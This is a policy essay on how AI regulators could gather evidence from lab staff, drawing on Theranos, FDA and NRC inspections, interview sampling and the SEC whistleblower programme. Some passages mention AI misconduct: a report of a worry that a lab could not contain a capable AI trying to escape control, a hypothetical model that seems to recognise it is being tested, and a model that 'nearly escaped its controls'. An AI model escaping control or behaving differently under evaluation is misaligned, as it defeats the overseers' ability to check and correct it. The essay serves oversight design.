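Theranos, a Silicon Valley company, sold blood tests that it said needed only a few drops from a finger. The main regulator of US medical laboratories is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which often works through state inspectors. CMS rules give inspectors more access to staff than the FDA's do. Inspectors can require a laboratory to let them interview all its personnel and watch every stage of testing, and to run samples for them.

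A California inspector visited Theranos in December 2013. Staff upstairs used ordinary commercial analysers, while the company's own device, the Edison, was in a room downstairs. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed Theranos, wrote in *Bad Blood* (2018) that managers ordered staff not to enter or leave the downstairs room during the visit. The inspector saw the upstairs laboratory and found fairly minor problems.

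Two junior employees soon knew much more than the inspector had seen. Erika Cheung ran quality-control samples, whose correct results are known in advance, and saw the Edisons repeatedly get them wrong. Colleagues discarded inconvenient results as outliers. Tyler Shultz was worried about proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their results. Theranos was reporting proficiency results from commercial analysers, even for tests that it ran on Edisons for patients. In March 2014 Shultz described this to New York's health department under a false name, and an official replied that it was a form of cheating. He and Cheung both raised their concerns inside the company, without effect, and resigned that April.

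Cheung wrote to CMS on 19 September 2015. Two federal inspectors arrived three days later and returned in November to carry out the laboratory's regular recertification and investigate a complaint. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". According to the inspection report, 29% of quality-control checks on the Edisons in October 2014 had fallen outside the acceptable range, the sort of failure Cheung had seen. Theranos then voided two years of Edison results. In July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

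CMS's rules had been much the same in 2013, but nobody had told the state inspector where to look. The letter only partly explains the difference, because CMS also sent experienced federal inspectors in 2015 and Carreyrou was already investigating. Still, an inspector with no tip could have picked one patient's result and asked to see the machine that produced it. An AI regulator can do the same with a safety score by asking which model version produced it and having an engineer find that version while the inspector watches.

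### Arriving without notice

Theranos's managers could control what the inspector saw because they knew when to keep staff out of sight. The FDA usually gives no notice of routine inspections of US drug factories, or of those prompted by a suspected problem. It normally gives notice of inspections it makes before approving a product, and it has announced most of its inspections abroad. When it announces a visit to a US factory, it generally gives at least five days' notice so that the right records and people are there. Under the manual, investigators are not to call this an appointment.

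Foreign factories often had weeks to prepare, according to the agency's May 2025 statement, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*. The FDA was then conducting about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year. It promised more surprise visits abroad, building on a pilot in India and China, and said it would clarify when investigators should refuse hotels and transport arranged by the companies they inspect. Miller and Zeta, two senior FDA officials, gave these figures for its offices in the two countries in mid-2026:

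| FDA office | Unannounced, fiscal 2025 | Unannounced, fiscal 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| India | 47% of 139 inspections | 87% of 76 |
| China | 19% of 192 inspections | 61% of 114 |

The percentages make the change in India look bigger than it was. They work out to about 65 surprise inspections there in 2025 and 66 in the part of 2026 that Miller and Zeta counted. The share rose mainly because the office did far fewer announced inspections. In China, the number of surprise inspections roughly doubled, from about 36 to 70.

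It is harder to say how much more a surprise visit finds. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Food and Medical Facilities* notes that the FDA reported serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even with the advance notice. But the foreign and American factories may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of notice. An earlier experiment in India, in 2014 and 2015, is more relevant. Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the rate of the most serious inspection outcomes rose by almost 60% when the FDA stopped giving long notice. This is suggestive, though the FDA did not choose the factories at random and inspectors may have looked harder during an experiment.

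The FDA can inspect a factory in India because it can block the company's products at the US border, though it has no power to force its way in. The EU could use access to its market in the same way to question engineers in San Francisco, where its inspectors have no right of entry. It would have to change the AI Act to make letting inspectors question staff a condition of selling a model in Europe, and labs would certainly object.

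Surprise would matter less for checking records at an AI lab than at a drug factory, because inspectors can use logs and stored copies of a model to see what happened months ago, as long as the lab has kept them. It matters more for interviews, since staff who don't know an inspector is coming can't rehearse. But if the visit is unannounced, the engineer who ran the test may be on holiday. A regulator could get most of the benefit of surprise by announcing the visit a week ahead and naming the engineers it wants to interview only on the morning of the visit. The lab would then have time to preserve its logs and make sure staff are available.

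## Arranging private interviews with lab staff

A regulator that waits until the morning of a visit to name the engineer it wants to interview gains little if her manager sits in. Drug inspectors usually accept an escort, but American nuclear and workplace-safety inspectors have had the right to question workers in private since the early 1970s.

### The nuclear and workplace-safety rules

An inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can talk privately with workers at a nuclear plant about radiation protection or anything else that the plant's licence and the NRC's rules cover. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consultation with workers during inspections* lets the inspector decide how much private conversation the inspection needs, so the plant can't cut the interviews short. Workers can also report a past or present problem to the inspector privately. According to the Code's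 *Notices, Instructions and Reports to Workers*, the plant's representatives may accompany the inspector for the rest of the visit, but the inspector can refuse the company of anyone who deliberately interferes.

The NRC also stations resident inspectors at power plants. A rule reproduced on FindLaw requires the plant to give them a free office with "visual and acoustic privacy" and the same access as regular employees. Staff at a power reactor may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Because the inspector's office is at the plant, an engineer can stop by for ten minutes without anyone arranging an interview, although a colleague may see her go in.

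These rights only help if inspectors use them. The NRC could already consult workers privately in the autumn of 2001, but it did not learn in time of Prasoon Goyal's doubts about the Davis-Besse inspections.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers far more employers. It lets inspectors "question privately" any employer, owner, operator, agent or employee (OSHA, *Inspections, Investigations, and Recordkeeping*). Under the agency's field manual, as summarised in J. J. Keller's *Is a company required to let OSHA privately interview an employee* (2025), inspectors interview non-managerial employees in private whatever the employer prefers. Where federal inspectors enforce the Act, they could already question an AI lab's engineer alone about a blocked fire exit, but they could not use that power to ask whether the model she tests would help someone make a weapon.

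Lawmakers could extend the same power to AI with a short clause. It should let the regulator question any current or former employee or contractor in private about a model's safety, and forbid the company from asking afterwards what the person said. Without such a clause, the regulator needs the lab's consent. It can ask each lab to agree to a standard interview procedure before any particular launch is at stake, when the lab has less reason to refuse.

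### Whose lawyer attends

An employee interviewed privately, without the company's lawyer, may need a lawyer of her own. Prosecutors charged people who had worked on the Davis-Besse letters, and an AI engineer who helped write a misleading safety report could likewise incriminate herself by explaining it honestly. She should be able to get legal advice before she explains it.

The employer will often offer to provide the employee's lawyer. The NRC addressed this in its rulemaking notice *Sequestration of Witnesses Interviewed Under Subpoena*. It accepted that people can generally bring a lawyer, or anyone else they like, to a voluntary interview. But when the employer in effect chooses the lawyer, that lawyer may have several clients with different interests, and the employee may not answer fully and candidly.

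The rule the NRC adopted applies only to interviews under subpoena. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sequestration of witnesses and exclusion of counsel in interviews conducted under subpoena*, each witness still chooses her own lawyer. The NRC can exclude a lawyer who represents multiple interests only if it has "concrete evidence" that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the investigation. It has to give written reasons within five working days. The witness can then appeal, which suspends the subpoena until the Commission decides. A lab about to release a model might benefit from that delay even if the witness lost the appeal.

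The NRC also normally keeps subpoenaed witnesses and their lawyers apart from other witnesses and theirs. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, does so too, under *Sequestration of witnesses and exclusion of Counsel* in the Code of Federal Regulations. AI regulators should do the same, because a law firm that attended ten interviews at a lab would know exactly who had said what, and the tenth employee would be aware of this.

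An AI law could avoid most arguments about exclusion by making the lab pay for an independent lawyer, whom the employee picks from a list the lab doesn't control. Without such a law, an interviewer can at least ask any lawyer who attends who their client is, who is paying them, and whether the company will see their notes. The employee should hear the answers before she decides whether to continue.

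Some employees may prefer a subpoena, because they can tell their manager they had no choice. A regulator with subpoena powers can issue one to anyone who asks, and keep the other interviews voluntary and less formal.

### Earlier interviews with AI lab staff

In March 2024, the company Gladstone AI published a report on AI and national security that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. One person worried that their lab could not contain a highly capable AI system that tried to escape its control. Axios's sources later said much the same about models that the labs had already built. Another expert, who had direct knowledge, said that a lab was gaming its safety tests. According to the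 report, technical staff at many labs privately considered their lab's security too weak to stop a sophisticated thief.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive and a co-author, told TIME that many of these people expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they spoke publicly. Even someone who doesn't fear dismissal may keep quiet in public because she hopes to influence the lab's next decision. A confidential interview lets her tell the government what she knows without giving up that hope.

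The published excerpts named neither the employees nor their labs, and the figure of 200 doesn't show how many of the experts worked at labs. Leaving out names protected the speakers, but readers couldn't tell which lab was supposedly gaming its tests, and the lab couldn't defend itself. A regulator can also keep names out of what it publishes, but it needs a private record of the lab, model and month each concern was about, or it will have nothing to check.

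Akash Wasil and four co-authors proposed in 2024 that governments should hold such interviews regularly. The interviews would be semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer has a list of questions but can follow up on the answers. In a companion paper, Wasil, Smith, Katzke and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, suggested asking lab employees about four subjects:

- the most impressive things their models can do
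- how far AI is speeding up the lab's own research
- which abilities worry them most for national security
- the company's safety plans and culture

US reporting rules under an executive order that President Trump has since revoked required developers to report the results of safety tests. But if staff noticed a dangerous ability during ordinary work, nobody had to tell the government. The state laws that now partly replace the order also rely mostly on fixed filings, so regular interviews with staff could still catch things the filings miss.

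Wasil and colleagues also imagine a company whose scientists disagree about whether a model's safeguards will hold. The executives side with the less worried scientists and release the model, and people soon find a way round the safeguards. Interviews could have revealed the disagreement in time. Because the case is invented, it shows where interviews might help but not how often they would. Holding interviews regularly also avoids singling people out. If a regulator interviews staff only when it suspects something, everyone at the lab will wonder about the first person it calls.

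Academic researchers have shown that lab staff will talk for an hour to interviewers who have no legal power to make them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. The interviewees included at least seven research scientists at leading AI companies and four who had left such companies. The interviewers first explained how they would protect anonymity, and the published list gives only each person's type of employer and job. These people had volunteered, though, and it is easier to talk about where AI is heading than about a colleague's botched test. The interviewers recorded the calls on Google Meet, but a regulator should probably use another company's service to interview Google's staff.

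### Choosing whom to interview

A regulator should start by asking the lab for a list of everyone who has worked on the model, with each person's team, role, manager and dates of employment. The list should include contractors and anyone who left in the past year or two. The regulator can then compare the list with the test logs. Anyone whose account appears in the logs but who isn't on the list should be among the first people the regulator interviews.

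The NRC issued guidance in April 2025 on choosing people for interviews about a plant's safety culture. Its inspectors pick names at random from the plant's rosters, aiming for about 20% of the ordinary staff and supervisors in the groups closest to the problem and 10% in the other main groups. They also plan to interview every group head and the managers above them. At group discussions, the inspectors check that the people who arrive are the ones they chose and question any substitutes. They ask supervisors to leave and talk to them separately.

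Those percentages suit a plant with hundreds of workers better than a small AI team. In the invented example of 40 people, 5 of whom hold the same material concern, suppose that the regulator interviews 10 at random. It misses all 5 only if they are all among the 30 people it doesn't interview. The chance of that is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) × (26/36) ≈ 0.22

The regulator therefore meets at least one of the five about 78% of the time. If each speaks openly half the time, the regulator hears the concern about 50% of the time. This is more than half of 78% because the sample often includes two or more of the five, and only one of them needs to speak openly.

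| People interviewed at random | Concern heard if everyone speaks openly | Concern heard if each speaks openly half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 23% |
| 8 | 69% | 42% |
| 10 | 78% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 77% |
| 40 | 100% | 97% |

In the same example, the company's coordinator got the concern to the regulator only 17% of the time, but this comparison is unfair because the coordinator consulted only three people, although they always spoke up. A coordinator who consulted ten people, each equally reluctant to speak, would get the concern through all three reviews about 25% of the time. Private interviews get it to the regulator twice as often because nobody edits what staff say.

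Ten interviews in which nobody mentions a problem are weak evidence that there isn't one. If the regulator initially thought it equally likely that five people held a concern or that nobody did, then after ten interviews in which it didn't come up, the chance that five people hold it is still about one in three.

A regulator can do much better than random selection if it correctly guesses which team knows about the problem. Suppose 8 of the 40 people ran the disputed test, and the regulator interviews 6 of them and 4 of the other 32. If all five doubters are on the testing team, and each still speaks openly half the time, the regulator has about a 92% chance of hearing the concern. If all five are elsewhere, the chance falls to about 28%. Interviewing some people at random outside the chosen team gives the regulator some protection against a wrong guess.

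These calculations assume that each doubter decides independently whether to speak. If a manager has warned the whole team to be careful, all five may stay silent. When they are equally likely to all speak or all stay silent, the chance of hearing the concern from ten random interviews is 39%, and interviewing all 40 people raises it only to 50%.

Former employees are useful to interview because they no longer have a manager to please. They may still own shares in the company, may have left angry, and may not know about its newest model. But they can tell the regulator which test to look at, and the regulator can then check the logs to see whether they were right.

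The regulator should also interview enough people to make it hard for the company to work out who said what. Interviewing ten people isn't enough if only one of them could have known about the problem. If the regulator asks the lab about a faulty answer key the day after it interviews the engineer who wrote the key, her managers will know where the question came from. It would be safer to interview everyone who worked on the answer key, wait a couple of weeks, and include the question in a longer list that the regulator could have drawn up from documents.

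### Why staff hold back

In the example, raising the chance that each doubter speaks openly from 50% to 80% would raise the chance of hearing the concern from 50% to 69%, without any extra interviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines why employees might withhold information from an outside reviewer. It covers reviews that companies commission voluntarily, but most of the reasons would also apply to a regulator.

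Employees may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues. The policy brief *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* reports that anonymous surveys suggest staff at AI companies have this fear. The regulator can reduce it by letting people see for themselves that an interview is private. It shouldn't use the lab's meeting rooms, calendars, laptops or video accounts, since the lab can usually see who uses them and when. It should also give everyone the same length of appointment, because colleagues will notice if most people return after 40 minutes and one returns after three hours.

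The interviewer has to be honest about the limits of this protection. NRC guidance has inspectors promise that "to the extent possible" they won't attribute what people say, and warn interviewees that they may be identifiable if the report includes details of an event in which only they took part. An engineer who hears that warning might say less. But if the interviewer promised more and the company then identified her, her colleagues would hear about it and might say nothing next time.

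Other employees keep quiet because they think nothing will change if they speak. An interviewer can help by telling people later what the regulator did with their information, or at least that somebody checked it. This takes little effort, but regulators could easily forget it.

Employees' financial interests are a harder problem. Lab employees often own shares that gain value when a launch goes well, and Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the rewards. They suggest that companies could pay bonuses for compliance and impose penalties for breaches. Bonuses could backfire, since a team that loses money when a reviewer finds a fault has one more reason not to mention it. Rewarding people for reporting faults would be better, even if the reports lead to a failed review.

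Legal worries are easier to address. Employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, and may fear that admitting what the company knew will help someone sue it. Before the interview, the regulator can send each employee a short letter explaining what the law lets her disclose, and ask the lab to confirm in writing that it agrees. US securities law goes further. Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede reports of possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

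People may also find it easier to talk about somebody else. The NRC's sample questions include whether the interviewee knows of anyone who "experienced a negative reaction for raising a safety issue". An engineer who would not call herself a victim may be willing to explain why a colleague no longer attends release meetings.

### Asking the questions

Badly designed questions can make staff testimony almost worthless. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of Opus 4.6. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in May 2026 and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

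One problem was the small sample. If a lab picked 16 employees at random from several thousand and all of them said that a model could not do a certain job, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about one employee in six believing that it could. METR also criticised the survey's framing and its coarse answer choices. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish an employee who sees a 2% chance of trouble from one who sees a 40% chance, because both will probably answer no. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to this sort of survey.

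Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. Interviewers can easily make the same mistake. An engineer who declines to discuss a test hasn't said the test was fine, so the notes should record that she declined.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. A regulator that receives a staff survey from a lab should therefore ask what the exact questions were, how the lab chose whom to survey, and how many of those people did not reply.

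In a private interview, the order of the questions matters as well as the wording. A regulator that suspects that a lab tested the wrong version of a model could ask an engineer:

1. What have you worked on in the past three months?
2. What worries you most about this model, if anything?
3. Has anyone argued about whether to release it, and what was the argument about?
4. How did you choose the version for the biological-weapons test, and what happened when you ran it?
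5. Here is what the company told us about that test. What does it leave out, and who would disagree with it?
6. What should I have asked you, and whom else should I talk to?

Open questions come first because a specific one reveals what the regulator suspects. If the interviewer began with "Did you test the wrong version?", an engineer might spend the hour on versions and never mention that the model seemed to recognise the test. She might also guess that a colleague had already talked. Every interviewee should hear the main questions in the same words so the regulator can compare the answers. The NRC recommends asking for real examples, so an interviewer at a lab might say, "Tell me about the last time somebody delayed a launch over safety."

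The question about the company's written answer is especially useful because the person who did the work can often spot an omission in a minute. Before asking it, the regulator should remove from the answer anything the lab keeps secret from most of its staff, and show the engineer only the paragraphs about her work.

The interviewer should then ask the engineer how sure she is of each important claim and how she knows it. Suppose she is 95% sure that the team tested an earlier version, because she loaded it herself, but only 30% sure that the later version would be more dangerous, which she heard from a colleague. An official who writes down "engineer says the model is more dangerous than reported" has combined these into a claim she never made. If the official recorded them separately, the regulator would know to check the version in the logs and ask the colleague about the danger.

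Most of these interviews should be one to one. The NRC also uses group discussions, which take less of its inspectors' time and can help people remember things. But it advises against them for sensitive subjects, or when participants worry about confidentiality. It also warns that people in a group may feel pressure to agree, as the engineers on the Challenger conference call may have.

### Cost, leaks and mistaken opinions

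Ten one-hour interviews take ten hours of the lab staff's time, plus whatever time they spend with lawyers. The regulator would spend more, because somebody has to study the test beforehand and write up the notes. That is manageable for one model. But interviewing 10% of a lab with several thousand employees would take several hundred interviews, more than the Boeing review panel held in a year. A regulator should interview that many people only if a lab is in serious trouble.

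Homewood and colleagues recommend appointing a company liaison to keep down the cost of a review. A coordinator can do this for private interviews without learning much. For example, the regulator could ask the coordinator to keep twenty people free on a given day, then interview ten of them away from the office.

Labs will also worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers many companies and many kinds of outside contractor, so it doesn't show how risky any single review is. But an engineer's knowledge of how to train a model can be worth stealing even if she never hands over a file. The regulator should use vetted interviewers, keep the notes off ordinary networks and record who reads them. It can also agree with the lab that interviewers will ask about training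 methods only when they need the answer to understand a specific danger. The regulator has to be the one who decides when that is, or the lab could declare any awkward subject a trade secret.

A company might reasonably object that it shouldn't have to answer for every opinion its employees hold. The NRC doesn't let its inspectors rely on what a single interviewee tells them unless another source supports it. That rule is right for a published finding or a fine, but it would be too strict for deciding what to look at next, since one engineer's word is reason enough to open a log file. Once the regulator has checked the log, it can ask the company to explain what it found there without mentioning the engineer. Some claims, such as what a manager said in a meeting, can't be checked against a log, and the regulator will have to weigh one person's word against another's.

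## Opening a reporting line that staff can use on their own

A reporting line is open to everyone at the lab on the day they notice a problem, whereas interviews reach only the staff a regulator picks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and what listed companies tell investors, launched a reporting line in 2011 and pays people whose information leads to large penalties. By late 2024 it had awarded them more than $2.2 billion, according to Law360's *Evaluating the SEC’s Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025).

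### From tip to award at the SEC

An employee starts by filling in a form that asks what happened, who did it and how she knows. She declares under penalty of perjury that her answers are true to the best of her knowledge. If she gives her name, the SEC must not disclose anything that could reasonably reveal her identity. If she wants to stay anonymous and still qualify for an award, she has to file through a lawyer, who checks her identity and keeps a signed copy of the form. The SEC learns who she is before it pays her, but it keeps her identity confidential.

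The SEC's Office of Market Intelligence reads tips first and decides which ones deserve an investigator's time. *Going Dark(er)*, by the law professor Platt (2023), explains that a separate Office of the Whistleblower answers a hotline, tracks the tips that investigators take up and assesses claims for awards.

Investigators often go back to the person who sent the tip. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, pointed staff to key witnesses and documents, and helped them prepare subpoenas. The whistleblower had earned an award but received no money, because the SEC had not yet collected any from the wrongdoers.

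If a case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and whistleblowers can claim an award of 10 to 30% of the money it collects. The percentage applies to the whole sum, so a $5 million sanction, fully paid, would bring an award of $500,000 to $1.5 million. For smaller awards, the SEC usually starts from the full 30%. It can pay less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it, and it cut eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025. It can pay more to people who also used their company's internal reporting system.

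The number of tips has grown quickly, but two prolific individuals account for much of the growth:

| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | Tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The SEC doesn't say how many people read the tips it receives. Its annual whistleblower reports gave the number of attorneys in the whistleblower office every year until fiscal 2022, when the figure was left out, and the fiscal 2025 report doesn't give it either. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites an estimate from Platt's research that 30 to 50 employees sift tips. If that is still about right, each of them has 540 to 900 whistleblower tips a year, or two to three hours per tip if they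 do nothing else. The SEC also gets ordinary complaints and referrals, which took the total for fiscal 2025 to a record 53,753 (Orrick, 2026), and the agency as a whole lost 17% of its staff that year (Outten & Golden, 2026). Three hours may be enough to recognise a familiar kind of investment fraud, but it would not be enough to find out whether a lab had tested the wrong version of a model.

### Awards since 2025

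The SEC became stricter about awards in 2025. By 4 September it had issued 84 orders denying awards and 17 granting them, a denial rate of 83%, compared with 67% in 2024 and 75% in 2023. These rates depend partly on who applies, since anyone can file a hopeless claim. But the SEC also changed how it interpreted its rules. In May 2025 it refused an award to people who had given their information to the press before sending it to the SEC, and said it would now look at what claimants had submitted, regardless of how the information had reached it.

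The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Wanamaker, 2026, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). But over the full year it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, up from 48 worth about $60 million the year before (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). That is still well below the $255 million it awarded in fiscal 2024.

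The recovery may not last, because awards come out of penalties, and penalties have fallen. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, but it counted $235 million of that as already satisfied in other proceedings. The remaining $860 million compares with about $2.7 billion the year before, after similar exclusions. A whistleblower's reward therefore depends on how keen the agency will be to fine companies several years after she reports, which she can't predict.

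Employees who report to their company first can also miss out on an award. Someone who reports internally has 120 days to send the same information to the SEC if she wants credit for the earlier date. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a woman who had complained to her company but had not gone to the SEC within that time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026). An AI regulator that pays awards should date a report from the day the employee told her company, provided she can show that she did.

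### Whether an outside line drains the internal ones

When the SEC programme began, many people worried that employees would skip their company's compliance office and go straight to the government for the money. A lab could raise the same concern about a regulator's reporting line, and the concern would be justified if staff stopped telling their managers about faults the managers could fix quickly.

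For several years the SEC published figures on how often companies already knew about the problems that whistleblower award recipients reported. In fiscal 2015 nearly half of recipients were current or former employees of the company they reported, and about 80% had raised the matter internally or knew the company was aware of it, according to Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends*. In fiscal 2019 seven of the eight recipients had reported their concerns to the company (SEC, 2020). Jackson Lewis reported that in fiscal 2021 about 60% of recipients were insiders, and more than 75% of those had raised the problem internally or knew the company was aware of it. The SEC dropped the figure from its fiscal 2022 report without explanation.

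So most of the insiders who won awards told the SEC about problems their employers already knew about. But the figures cover only the few people whose tips led to large penalties, so they leave out anyone who sent a weak tip straight to the SEC and never heard back. "Knew that the company was aware" also includes employees who never told anyone. The figures can't show how many people would have reported internally if the SEC programme had not existed. They are evidence against the strong claim that paying for tips destroys internal reporting, but paying may still reduce it somewhat.

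Dinesh Thakur at Ranbaxy and Erika Cheung at Theranos both raised their concerns internally first, as whistleblowers usually do. An outside line gives people like them somewhere to go when internal reporting fails. It may also improve internal reporting, since a manager who knows that an engineer can go to the regulator has more reason to listen to her.

### Studies of fraud, and their limits for safety

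Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with about 17% of the detections and the SEC with only 7%. Employees accounted for 41% in healthcare, where the government is a big customer and the False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without that prospect.

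This is good evidence that employees detect things regulators miss, and reasonable evidence that money helps, although healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards. It is less useful for dangers at an AI lab that break no law. A fraud usually leaves victims and false accounts, and most people agree it was wrong once it is exposed. But an engineer who thinks a safety test is too easy is disagreeing with her colleagues, and it may never become clear who was right.

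In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied roughly two million reports to internal hotlines at more than a thousand US public companies, using records from a firm that runs such hotlines. Companies whose staff made more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them. A regulator should therefore worry about a lab that boasts of having had no internal reports. The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines, because well-run companies may both attract reports and avoid trouble. Fines and lawsuits are also poor measures of AI safety, since a model that nearly escaped its controls might lead to neither.

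Experiments can better isolate the effect of money. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) had people in a laboratory decide whether to report a law-breaking manager whose conduct harmed others. Rewards made reporting more likely and did little to weaken other motives. Letting outsiders judge the whistleblower made reporting more likely when those outsiders understood the harm, and less likely when they didn't. The finding about outsiders may be more relevant to AI, where even a well-informed neighbour would struggle to see why a discarded test run matters. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which also found that rewards increase reporting but that experiments conflict on whether rewards crowd out moral motives.

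Rewards also seem to deter some misconduct. Platt cites several studies suggesting that the SEC programme has reduced certain types of securities fraud. These studies can't show whether a reward would make a lab more careful about something it is allowed to do.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri, at Oxford, and Baker, at the research organisation RAND, wanted to advise governments on a whistleblower office for AI. They picked 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Beri spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on most of them, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. Where evidence was missing, the paper gives a range.

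| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for financial motives doesn't show that money is unimportant. Four people, three of whom worked for private companies, received death threats in retaliation.

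Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. The AI office should:

1. pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any sanction
2. make sanctions high enough to cancel the gain from breaking the law
3. ban retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for a complaint
4. offer witness protection where someone threatens violence
5. accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform
6. protect identities with good cybersecurity
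7. have enough staff and money to process tips
8. publicise itself, including through mandatory training
9. build trust, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders
10. advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to think someone broke the rules

These are sensible, though the 30 cases support some of them much better than others. Everyone in the sample came forward, and did so successfully enough to become well known. The paper acknowledges this limitation. Suppose that 100 employees know about a danger and 10 report it, 9 of them for moral reasons. If 81 of the 90 who stayed silent also had strong moral feelings, morality did not distinguish the two groups, and a researcher who met only the 10 could not discover this. Beri and Baker tried to reduce the problem by noting what they could about colleagues who had kept quiet, but they had little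 information.

The figure for anonymity is particularly unreliable, because whistleblowers who stay anonymous are unlikely to end up on a list of famous ones. About 20% of SEC award winners in fiscal 2015 had filed anonymously. The finding on retaliation could be overstated, because famous cases may have provoked unusual anger, or understated, because the list leaves out people whom retaliation frightened into silence.

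The strongest lesson is probably about trust. At least 12 of the 30 reported even though they doubted that anyone would act. An AI office can address that doubt without any new law by handling reports well and letting staff see that it does.

### Taking concerns that break no rule

The SEC uses its form to ask about possible violations of securities law. An AI regulator that copied the form would ask an engineer to name the rule her lab had broken, and many of the people with the most useful information would not finish the report. An engineer who leaves crashed attempts out of a biological-weapons score, or a manager who overrules a colleague's doubts about a model's safeguards, may not have broken any rule.

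An AI line should instead accept any material concern, whether or not it involves a breach. The form could ask:

- Which model, test or system is this about, and what did you see?
- How do you know, and how sure are you?
- What could go wrong, and how soon? Is there a launch date?
- What record would confirm this, and what would show that you are mistaken?
- Roughly how many people know about it?
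- Have you told anyone at the company, and may we contact it?

The answer about how many people know tells the regulator how carefully it has to disguise any question it then puts to the lab.

A line this broad will attract complaints about pay and general pessimism about AI. The regulator's staff can refer pay complaints to a labour agency and count the expressions of pessimism without opening a case. A bigger problem is that most whistleblower statutes don't cover every material concern. The regulator can accept reports that the law doesn't protect, but it should warn employees about the gap on the first screen, before they type anything that could get them fired.

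### Whether to pay

An award that is a percentage of a fine works badly for AI. Suppose that Illinois and the EU copied the SEC's terms, including the threshold of more than $1 million (or the same number of euros):

| What the report leads to | Award at 10–30% |
|---|---|
| The highest Illinois fine for a first violation, $1 million | Nothing, because the fine doesn't exceed the threshold |
| The highest Illinois fine for a later violation, $3 million | $300,000 to $900,000 |
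| The highest EU fine for a lab with a turnover of €10 billion, €300 million | €30 million to €90 million |
| A lab fixes a lawful but dangerous flaw before launch | Nothing |

A safety regulator should want the last of these outcomes most, but it earns the employee no award. An employee who expected €90 million from a fine would have some reason to let the launch go ahead and report it afterwards. A power like the SEC's to cut awards for delay would help, as long as someone could prove when she found out.

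Beri and Baker would set rewards above 30% unless fines are very high, because AI staff give up unusually lucrative careers. They note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few governments will offer whistleblowers more than that. Some worry that rewards attract false tips, but Beri and Baker point out that false tips do little harm to compliance unless they succeed. They are right about companies' incentives, but false tips still take up the time of the people who have to read them.

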